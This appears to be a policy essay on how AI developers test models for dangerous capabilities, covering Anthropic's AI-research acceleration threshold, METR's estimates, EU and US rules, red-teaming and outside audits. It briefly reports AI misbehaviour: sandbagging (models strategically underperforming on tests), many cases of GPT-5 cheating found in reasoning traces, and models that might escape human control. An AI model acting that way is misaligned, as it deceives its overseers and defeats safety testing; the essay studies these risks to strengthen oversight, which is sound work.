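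In the policy's example of doubling, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for combined growth of ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithmic efficiency must grow 27-fold, which is three years of its earlier growth (3 × 3 × 3). Algorithms must therefore improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

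Researchers would have to speed up even more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that they also need computing power to test their ideas. She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important. If researchers work L times as fast with the same computing power, they then find improvements only √L times as fast. Combined with the policy's example, this gives

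overall speed-up = (1 + √L) / 2

so doubling progress requires L = 9. Cotra's own range is four to nine. She thinks that the figure by now may be nearer ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Productivity measures are therefore little help in judging whether the threshold has been met until they are converted into gains in the speed of progress. They also vary widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer per day, which the company says almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from the same rise that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though colleagues disagreed. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times in informal polls in October. Under the formula above, a twofold gain in labour speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.2, and a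 twelvefold gain by a factor of 2.2.

### What Anthropic plans to do at the threshold

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training or selling models. Its plan is to:

- complete well-funded "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from its published principles for Claude;
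- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by studying their internal workings and by trying to defeat its own auditing methods;
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws;
- publish its progress and findings on all of these in Risk Reports, with a review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

Anthropic had already begun some of this work. The threshold also defines what the policy calls a "highly capable" model. The two remaining promises to delay apply only to such models, and both depend on what competitors do. K, the cost of crossing, is therefore far lower than when Anthropic expected this threshold to require something close to a pause.

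### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August Risk Report covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Anthropic's models probably could not yet replace its researchers. In November the company wrote that even the later Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing so.

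It was much harder to decide whether progress had doubled. The best tests of individual research tasks had saturated, so Anthropic relied on indicators of how fast its research was moving. In the public report, it put the acceleration below a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

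METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that calling the result roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two, as the public version did. Both descriptions are true, but a reader of the public version would probably have pictured something like 1.5.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. These findings are compatible because Anthropic set the threshold to mark the start of a dangerous trend. METR didn't accuse the company of getting the answer wrong. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026)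 notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

When an estimate is this close to the threshold, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that the threshold had not been crossed. A best guess of just under 2, with more than 2 plausible, would not have shown that, so action would have been required. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met "if we determine" that it is, so a company in real doubt can treat it as not met, and the same evidence did not require action in August 2026.

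### METR's estimate for October

METR published a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing researchers, but they did not test the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

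The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so measurement error alone leaves a substantial chance that the true figure is above 2. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

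METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guessed that by October AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. On the 1.9 estimate, AI would account for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, which alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline. The policy requires only that AI produce a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% would easily be enough. But the 80% is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the figure.

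Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR reported that reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". AP (2026) summarised the study as showing that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

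Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details that could also help other labs accelerate. That is a plausible reason to withhold training data and methods, but a weaker one for the public August report to sound more certain than the private one, since METR could later publish the private report's doubts without revealing any sensitive details.

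Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted version. She concluded from the public version and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This doesn't directly contradict METR's review, which was about the models of mid-July, while the study she relied on describes October. A quantity growing this fast could easily have been below the threshold in mid-July and above it by October.

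### How the baseline changes the answer

The online commenter dprkay (2026) writes in *dprkay's Shortform* that the recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was about 15.3 points a year. If the earlier rate was instead 14.5 points, the same recent progress would be exactly a doubling, and if it was 17 points, the acceleration would be only 1.7 times. Whether Anthropic has met the threshold therefore depends on a difference of less than one point a year in its earlier rate of improvement.

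The policy's baseline is the fastest extended stretch of progress without much help from AI, but METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Part of that period was relatively slow for Anthropic, which could make the later rise look larger than it was. The policy also leaves unclear whether the fastest pace Anthropic has "observed" means its own pace or the whole industry's.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may have come from the same change in training methods that had earlier sped up OpenAI's progress. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credited coding agents for this, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic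 had no such speed-up until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled.

If that is right, Anthropic's acceleration fails the attribution condition, and a baseline that included OpenAI's pace in 2025 would show little acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) lends the idea some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and identified reasoning models as the cause. The objection also fits METR's view that causes other than AI had mattered in late 2025. It doesn't explain why METR thought AI had since become the main cause, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

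METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Earlier scores may have been too low because testing did not elicit the models' full ability. Under-eliciting older models makes later progress look faster, while under-eliciting the newest models makes it look slower. As a rough example that compares only the first and last models of a year, scores might rise by 29 points. If weak elicitation hides 1.5 points of the last model's ability, the measured rise is 27.5 points, and the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.8. A company could lower its estimate this way without changing the formula, but it would have to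 under-elicit its best model consistently across many benchmarks, including those it uses to sell the model.

A simpler option would be to leave the newest models out of the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on public models alone, one can argue that ability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise grew at the old rate. METR's data on unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's published estimate rose from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model, and METR's estimate, which included further internal models, was 1.9. Only Anthropic has these models, so it has a good deal of control over when outsiders can see that progress has sped up.

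dprkay redrew the chart with several different sets of models. A jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted quite well. METR had argued against a jump as the whole explanation, but this version has both a jump and a faster trend afterwards.

| Choice of indicator or method | Pace compared with baseline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's leading indicator in August, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
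| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| AECI, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, including all developers' models | 1.4 |
| AECI before the latest internal models, according to Mowshowitz | about 1.7 |
| AECI with a jump at Mythos and a new trend, according to dprkay | 1.63 |

None of the single figures in this table crosses the threshold if it is applied strictly. METR still settled on about two because it also relied on the evidence that readers can't see. The figures 1.97, 1.9, 1.7 and 1.63 all round to 2. The policy doesn't specify an index, a statistical method or a rounding rule, so honest people could read the same data and disagree about whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

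### The declaration

The threshold next came up in Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public, which the company filed on 26 October and amended twice. Zinner compared the three versions. In the original, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

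Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it only expects. This is sensible because benchmark scores reflect finished research, so an acceleration may have been under way for months by the time the scores prove it.

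However, a declaration based on forecasts is hard to check. Anthropic didn't state which future models it had in mind, how large an acceleration it expected or when. It had redacted forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's study. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

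Those implications may depend on how Anthropic words its finding. A heavily redacted Risk Report must have an outside review if it covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming a current model that meets it, so this review may not be required yet, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request one. The broader plan for logs, security research and assessments applies to the threshold itself, so the declaration should bring the plan into force. Anthropic promised further reports.

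### Reading a motive into 1.97

Anthropic's August figure of 1.97 is limited evidence that the company nudged its result below the threshold of 2, though it looks about as suspicious as any figure could. A quantity that rises gradually towards 2 has to pass through the values just below it. If a company's published estimates rise in steps of 0.2, one of them is certain to fall within 0.2 of the threshold, and there is an even chance that one falls within 0.1. A company that always nudged its results to just under the threshold would produce such a figure every time, so seeing one at most doubles the odds of nudging. Someone who had thought there was a one in five chance of nudging should now think it is at most one in three. The auditors in Gujarat were exposed by many readings just under the limit, which independent measurements then contradicted. Anthropic has one such reading, and the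 researchers who checked it mostly leaned the same way as the company.

Low estimates were also common among people with no safeguards to pay for. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's estimate was closer to METR's eventual figure than theirs were.

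The timing of the last rule change is also somewhat suspicious, because Anthropic revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date its August report covers. The main change excluded steady or slowing progress. Anthropic's progress was speeding up, so the change probably did not affect the result.

The contrast between the public and private reports is better evidence of a motive than the number is. Anthropic knew in August that it might have crossed the line and told the public only that it hadn't. It didn't need weak testing to do this, and a costly threshold should encourage this kind of lenient presentation. Yet crossing would have required fairly little of Anthropic under the new policy, and the company gave METR the documents that exposed the difference. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic with voluntarily publishing a lot of new information in August,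 some of it alarming.

By November the incentives had changed as well. A company can face lawsuits if it leaves a serious risk out of a prospectus, and investors may find rapid progress attractive. Both favoured declaring the threshold met. Anthropic's estimates had risen in the meantime, so the evidence alone may explain the declaration, but neither the declaration nor the August report is a pure test of Anthropic's candour.

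## Rules that require thorough elicitation

A company that decides for itself how hard to test a model can keep the results below a threshold without breaking any promise. Regulators and researchers have therefore tried to write rules for how hard companies must test. Some rules specify the testing itself, such as the number of attempts a model gets. Compliance is easy to check, but a company can do all the required testing and still miss capabilities that an attacker would find. Other rules set a goal, such as matching the most skilled attacker, but don't specify how to verify that a company has met it.

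### The European Union's code

The European Union's rule does some of both. It is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Before putting such a model on the European market, a company must assess whether the model could help with weapons of mass destruction, enable large cyberattacks, escape human control or manipulate people on a large scale.

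Testers must use elicitation methods that are at least "state-of-the-art" and minimise the risk of both under-elicitation and sandbagging. The Code's examples include better prompts, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and more computing power per answer. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model. They must also give the model the tools it will have in ordinary use. In Meta's 2024 hacking tests, models had no tools and no room to reason, so the tests would have met neither requirement.

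The Code also requires testers to have relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years' work in the field, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The company must pay for long runs and reruns, and for engineers who look for bugs and refusals that might cause "artificially lowered capability estimates". This duty directly addresses one-sided rechecking by making the company look for faults behind low scores. A team that knew of a bug in its scaffold ten days before a launch would have to fix it before launching.

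The company then sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must describe how the company elicited the model's abilities, what resources its testers had, and what foreseeable conditions would undermine its conclusion that the risk is acceptable. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. When the company judges the risk, it has to leave a safety margin for possible under-elicitation, but the Code doesn't specify how large.

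The full elicitation standard applies to a complete risk assessment, which a company must carry out at least before it puts a model on the market. Between these assessments, it can run lighter tests at times it chooses, and these don't have to meet the standard. A model the company keeps for its own use may therefore get only the lighter tests. A company can also skip outside evaluation of a model that scores no higher on simple benchmarks than one it has already shown to be safe. This creates another threshold at which a low score saves money, although those benchmarks must meet the Code's general standard for testing.

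### Who is bound, and by what

The Code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's questions and answers, but a company that doesn't sign must comply with the AI Act some other way. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. Most of the relevant companies have signed.

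Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand information and access to models, have a model withdrawn, and fine providers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

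A fine of this size could change whether weak testing pays. In the earlier invented example, exposure cost the company 200 million, and weak testing paid as long as the chance of exposure was below 0.26. Adding a fine of 300 million, which is 3% of a turnover of 10 billion, would lower the break-even chance to 52/500, or about 0.10.

The fine deters only if someone can detect weak testing and prove it. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the group Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office also has help from a panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI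 Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The channel may matter more than the panel for elicitation, since employees know which tests the company skipped.

### American state laws

American state laws leave elicitation largely to developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and to follow it. It doesn't specify how many attempts to give the model, which tools to supply, or whether to test a version that doesn't refuse requests.

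From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). None of these duties sets a standard for how thoroughly developers must elicit capabilities. If Illinois auditors check a company against its own framework, they can enforce only what the company chose to include.

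Laws of this kind give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. A company that commits to ten attempts per task breaks its framework if it allows nine, but it is almost impossible to catch a company breaking a commitment to "appropriate" testing. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was possible only because OpenAI had written a fairly specific requirement. The fines are also small. In the invented example, adding a fine of 1 million to the 200 million lowers the break-even chance of exposure only from 0.260 to 0.259.

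The European terms could still apply in America through companies' own documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates a possible framework for both places, based mainly on the EU chapter and secondarily on SB 53. A company that copied the example's elicitation terms into its official Californian framework would have to follow them there too. METR warned that it did not consider the example state-of-the-art or think it would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

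### What companies have promised

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, had an unusually demanding clause on elicitation. Besides showing that a realistic attacker could not get useful results, Anthropic had to explain the model's test scores and check that they reflected its ability rather than faults in the tests. It also had to forecast how far better elicitation might raise the scores before the next round of testing. Once six months' worth of elicitation improvements had accumulated, it had to treat the model as due for full testing again, even without further training.

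If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Under this rule, weak testing should lead to safeguards rather than a finding that the model lacks the capability, so a company gains by testing well. The flaw was that Anthropic itself decided whether its evidence was good enough. It ruled out the research capability in Claude Opus 4.6 while admitting that the margin was unclear.

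Version 3.0 replaced the clause with the looser promise of "significant effort".

| Rule | What it requires of elicitation | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | State-of-the-art methods that match likely misusers and expected use | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever the company's framework promises | The state's Attorney General |
| New York's RAISE Act | No specific standard | State officials |
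| Illinois's SB 315 | No specific standard | Independent auditors, from 2028 |
| Anthropic's version 2.2 | Proof that a realistic attacker's methods don't draw out the capability | Anthropic's leaders |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 | "Significant effort" | Mainly Anthropic, with outside review in some cases |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | An aim to use the highest settings, the best scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |

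### Matching the attacker

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, but it can be an upper bound on what a particular attacker could do with it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* develops this idea. A company hires a "red team" of testers to play the part of the attackers it is worried about. If the team is at least as capable as those attackers and can't get a dangerous result, the attackers probably can't either. The red team is then a "bounding adversary".

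Judging whether a company has met this standard means comparing its testers' labour and skill with those of likely attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists likely to try to misuse the model and are more skilled. Real teams can be much smaller. Six people working for the Code's 20 business days put in 960 hours, about half of what one determined attacker could manage in a year. The team's better skills, inside knowledge and access to a version of the model without refusals may make up the difference, but the company should have to argue that they do.

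The red team must also be compared with all the likely attackers together, because even if it easily outperforms the typical attacker, another attacker could find a trick it missed. Suppose that 200 people try to misuse a model, each working separately with a 1% chance of finding such a trick. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

No company can hire a team to match the wider AI research community, which keeps publishing better scaffolds and training methods. Redwood Research therefore suggests forecasting these improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. That works if the model stays on the company's servers, because the company can add safeguards when a new method raises the score. It can't do that once it has released the weights or someone has stolen them, so it would have to leave a wider margin for later improvements from the start.

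The standard also doesn't work for models that might cause harm on their own. A red team can match a human attacker's skill, but the danger from these models comes from what they might do, including things no human would think of trying.

### Stating the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to list and defend every important assumption behind their tests. To conclude that an existing model is safe, a developer has to assume that it has considered every way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real tasks they represent, and that its elicitation was adequate. To predict that future models will be safe, it has to make further assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does. Outside experts would review the justifications.

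For example, OpenAI compared o3 with experts in its biology tests and drew a conclusion about novices. Under this proposal, it would have had to write down the assumption connecting the two, and a reviewer could have asked for evidence for it.

As in their other paper, Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about elicitation when the danger is human misuse than when it is a model acting autonomously. In the second case, they don't know how anyone could justify calling elicitation adequate. They would still run tests whose assumptions nobody can defend, but they would not accept the results as an argument for safety. They also want development to stop if the justifications are inadequate.

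Since they believe that developers can't yet justify several of the assumptions, applying the proposal strictly could halt frontier development now. That would make K enormous and shift the pressure from the tests to the justifications. The developer would have a strong incentive to call a doubtful assumption sound. Karnofsky said Anthropic's staff felt this kind of pressure with their risk assessments. Outside reviewers would resist some of it, but they would know that rejecting one paragraph could stop a company's work. A milder consequence, such as applying the next level of safeguards, would give developers and reviewers less reason to be dishonest.

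### Written protocols

The term "state-of-the-art" means little unless testers agree on good practice. Under METR's 2024 *Guidelines for capability elicitation*, testers should separate failures that a little more work would fix from failures that show a real lack of ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a protocol for elicitation experiments and a checklist in July 2025. The institute argued that the field still had to establish shared practices, with common tools and places to exchange results responsibly.

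Until there is a written protocol for elicitation, a company accused of weak testing can say that its methods were as good as anyone's. With a protocol, a regulator can compare the company's methods against it. The protocol also protects an honest company, which can show that it did everything its peers would have done, even if someone later gets a higher score from its model.

### Results with and without safeguards

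*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies test every model both with and without its safeguards. Testing with safeguards measures whether they work, but a company that runs only that test can mistake a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 answered more than 70% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, but complied less than 15% of the time when the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. If o1 knew about 72% of the answers and complied with 15% of the requests at random, it would answer only about 11% of them correctly. A tester who looked only at that figure would badly underestimate what o1 knew. GPT-4o knew about as much as o1 but complied with half of the dangerous requests, a difference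 that testing knowledge alone would have missed.

Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely published test results both with and without safeguards in early 2025. Google reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Customers could fine-tune two versions of that model on data of their choice, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Meta described some of its hacking tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused. A rule that requires testing without safeguards should therefore also set a maximum refusal rate.

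The final EU Code, like an earlier draft, requires companies to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the "fully elicited" model without safeguards.

### STREAM and the missing details

STREAM is a checklist of what companies should publish about their tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Researchers developed it in 2025 with advice from governments, civil society and AI companies. Its elicitation items include the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and a detailed description of the methods. The checklist also covers how many times the company ran the test, how scores changed under other conditions, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

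Three people who helped develop the 23 reporting criteria applied them to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues found that each of 16 criteria was at least partly met by at least one report. All three reports missed the other seven, which included full details of elicitation, a statement of what results would have overturned the company's conclusion, and sample questions. Reporting on individual tests was patchier. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its test of laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions, while Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 on any test.

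Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made the model look considerably less capable than a comparison with human experts would have. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have equalled them on the other three. This comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test.

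A reporting standard doesn't require a company to test well. A company could meet every STREAM criterion while openly reporting that it gave its model one attempt per question and no tools. But readers would know how weak the testing was, and the company would have to defend its choice. In the earlier inequality, disclosure raises q, the chance that someone exposes weak testing, without changing the cost of testing. The three reports date from spring 2025 and cover one kind of danger, so they are poor evidence of practice in late 2026. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was generally becoming more detailed.

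### A rule that someone could check

Suppose that a law required companies to register their test settings before seeing any results. For a test of hacking ability, a company might lodge this plan with a regulator:

- The model gets 100 tasks, and the safeguards apply if it solves at least 40%.
- It gets ten attempts at each task, and one success counts as solving it.
- It uses standard hacking tools and whichever scaffold scores best on the company's own coding benchmarks.
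- Each attempt can use up to $20 of computing power, with no earlier cutoff.
- The company tests the release version and a version fine-tuned for hacking that doesn't refuse, and the higher score counts.
- Staff examine failures and successes equally closely for faults. They can rerun the test only to correct a specific fault, must repeat all 100 tasks, and must log every run.

Testing two versions with 1,000 attempts each would cost at most $40,000 in computing power. Fine-tuning and staff time would add much more, but the total would still be small compared with the 60 million that safeguards cost in the earlier example.

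In a hypothetical case, the release version scores 24% and the fine-tuned version 36%. Without the rule, the company could stop testing and honestly report that it had ruled out the capability. Under the rule, its staff read the failed attempts and find that the scaffold sometimes dropped the connection to the target. They fix the fault and rerun everything, and the fine-tuned version now scores 43%, so the safeguards apply. The log includes both results.

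The rule also lets a company dismiss a false alarm. If the first score is 43% and staff find that the answers to six of the solved tasks were already online, they can remove those tasks. That leaves 37 solved out of 94, or 39.4%, just below the trigger. But they can do this only if they have examined the failures with the same care, and if they found the connection fault there, they must fix it and rerun the test.

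An auditor could check much of this without knowing anything about hacking. Two full rounds on both versions account for at most 4,000 attempts. If the company's servers recorded 5,000, at least 1,000 attempts are missing from the log.

Registration stops a company from choosing its settings after seeing the score, but the company could still register weak settings. The plan therefore refers to the company's best coding scaffold, which the company has a commercial reason to improve. A company could also practise on similar tasks to learn which settings give a low score, and the log would not show this unless the rule also covered those runs.

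Testers may think of a better method partway through a registered test plan. The rule should let them try it, as long as they log the attempt and count any valid higher score. Otherwise, registering the plan would itself cause under-elicitation. Counting the highest score lets luck inflate the result if testers try enough variations, so the plan could limit how many they try.

Reed and colleagues recommend a looser version, in which a company publishes in advance what evidence would indicate a much higher risk than it expects. The company could still revise its interpretation afterwards, but readers could see that it had changed its mind. This approach suits tests that need a lot of judgement.

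### Objections

Any list of methods will soon be out of date. If a regulator had made Meta's method of April 2024 the standard, Project Zero would have shown it to be badly inadequate within two months. The phrase "state-of-the-art" avoids this problem but leaves companies unsure what they must do. The chairs who drafted the EU chapter urged the Commission to keep issuing guidance and to make emergency updates possible. Companies that sign the chapter must review their own frameworks at least every 12 months, which is slow given that elicitation can improve substantially in six. Tying the requirement to the best scaffold a company uses for its products partly solves this, because the standard then rises whenever the products improve.

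A company can also meet the requirements without testing thoroughly, for example by having people with doctorates spend twenty days running one poor script many times. The EU's random samples of test attempts offer some protection, because a reader can see that a model stopped before finishing a task or lacked an obvious tool. If a bug spoils 30% of the attempts, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five random samples will show it. If it spoils 10%, the chance is only 41%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 30 the chance of catching the rarer bug rises to 96%. Skilled staff still have to read the samples and recognise the fault, and the Office may not have such staff.

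The main difficulty is that nobody can prove elicitation was complete. A rule can avoid requiring such proof by listing the methods a company must try, because it is much easier to establish that a company did not try fine-tuning than that fine-tuning would have revealed a dangerous ability. But a company that has tried everything on the list may then treat its rule-out as certain. The EU's safety margin and the burden of proof in Anthropic's version 2.2 were meant to prevent this by making the company responsible for the remaining doubt. For human misuse, matching the elicitation effort of likely attackers may be enough. For autonomous models, no amount of prescribed effort supports a confident rule-out, so a company that can't show the ability is absent should apply the safeguards.

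Publishing elicitation methods may also help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. An attacker could benefit from fine-tuning data or a prompt that gets useful answers about pathogens, but not from the number of attempts, the amount spent or the refusal rate, which are often what a reader most needs to judge a score. Reed and colleagues suggest giving the full sensitive details to an independent third party, who would confirm publicly that the testing followed good practice, which STREAM counts as disclosure. They also suggest publishing a single sample question with the dangerous words removed, as OpenAI has done. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since a good scaffold is worth money, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a redaction is for security or commercial reasons. The confidential reports that companies send to the AI Office largely avoid both problems,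 but the public must rely on the Office to read them critically.

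## Elicitation by outside testers

Under all of these rules, the company still runs the tests and pays for safeguards if the score is high. An outside tester doesn't pay for safeguards, so K in the earlier inequality is zero and a low score saves the tester nothing. But the auditors in Gujarat didn't pay for pollution controls either, and many reported false readings while the plants chose and paid them. A tester's independence therefore also depends on who selects the tester, what the tester may examine and who can block publication.

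### Three jobs for an outsider

An outsider can run the model itself, check how the developer tested it, or review the developer's written conclusion.

Testers who run the model themselves need the most access. They need a version without refusals, time to build and debug a scaffold, and ideally permission to fine-tune the model. They also need its reasoning traces, the text it writes while working towards an answer, because these can show whether it couldn't do a task or didn't try. If the company uses a stronger model internally, testers need access to that one too.

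To check the developer's method, outsiders need its prompts, scaffold, scores and transcripts early enough for the company to change something. For gpt-oss, outside experts reviewed OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning over several weeks but didn't repeat it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise for such large experiments. Reviewers can spot a missing tool in a transcript, but they can't tell how much the tool would raise the score unless someone reruns the test with it.

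To review the conclusion, a reviewer needs the unredacted report and the evidence behind it. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key staff. A reviewer can catch an unsupported inference, such as Anthropic's decision to count a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". But if weak testing produced a score far below the model's real ability, an otherwise sound argument based on that score may pass review. Only someone who runs the model can measure that gap, as METR did when it got a much higher RE-Bench score than Anthropic from the same model.

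### METR's tests of GPT-5

METR ran its own tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 before the model's release in August 2025 and estimated the model's time horizon at a little over two hours. OpenAI let METR see reasoning traces, which METR searched with another AI. METR says in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that this search helped it determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The search also found many cases of cheating.

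METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about the model and its development. Testers can't learn some of these facts just by running the model. For instance, a company could have trained a model's reasoning to look harmless, and testers couldn't tell by reading it. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

Such a checklist could help counter under-elicitation. If an outsider asks whether anyone at the company has seen higher scores with a different set-up, the company has to disclose any such scores, refuse to answer or lie. Asking takes almost no effort, though it can't uncover an ability that nobody at the company has looked for.

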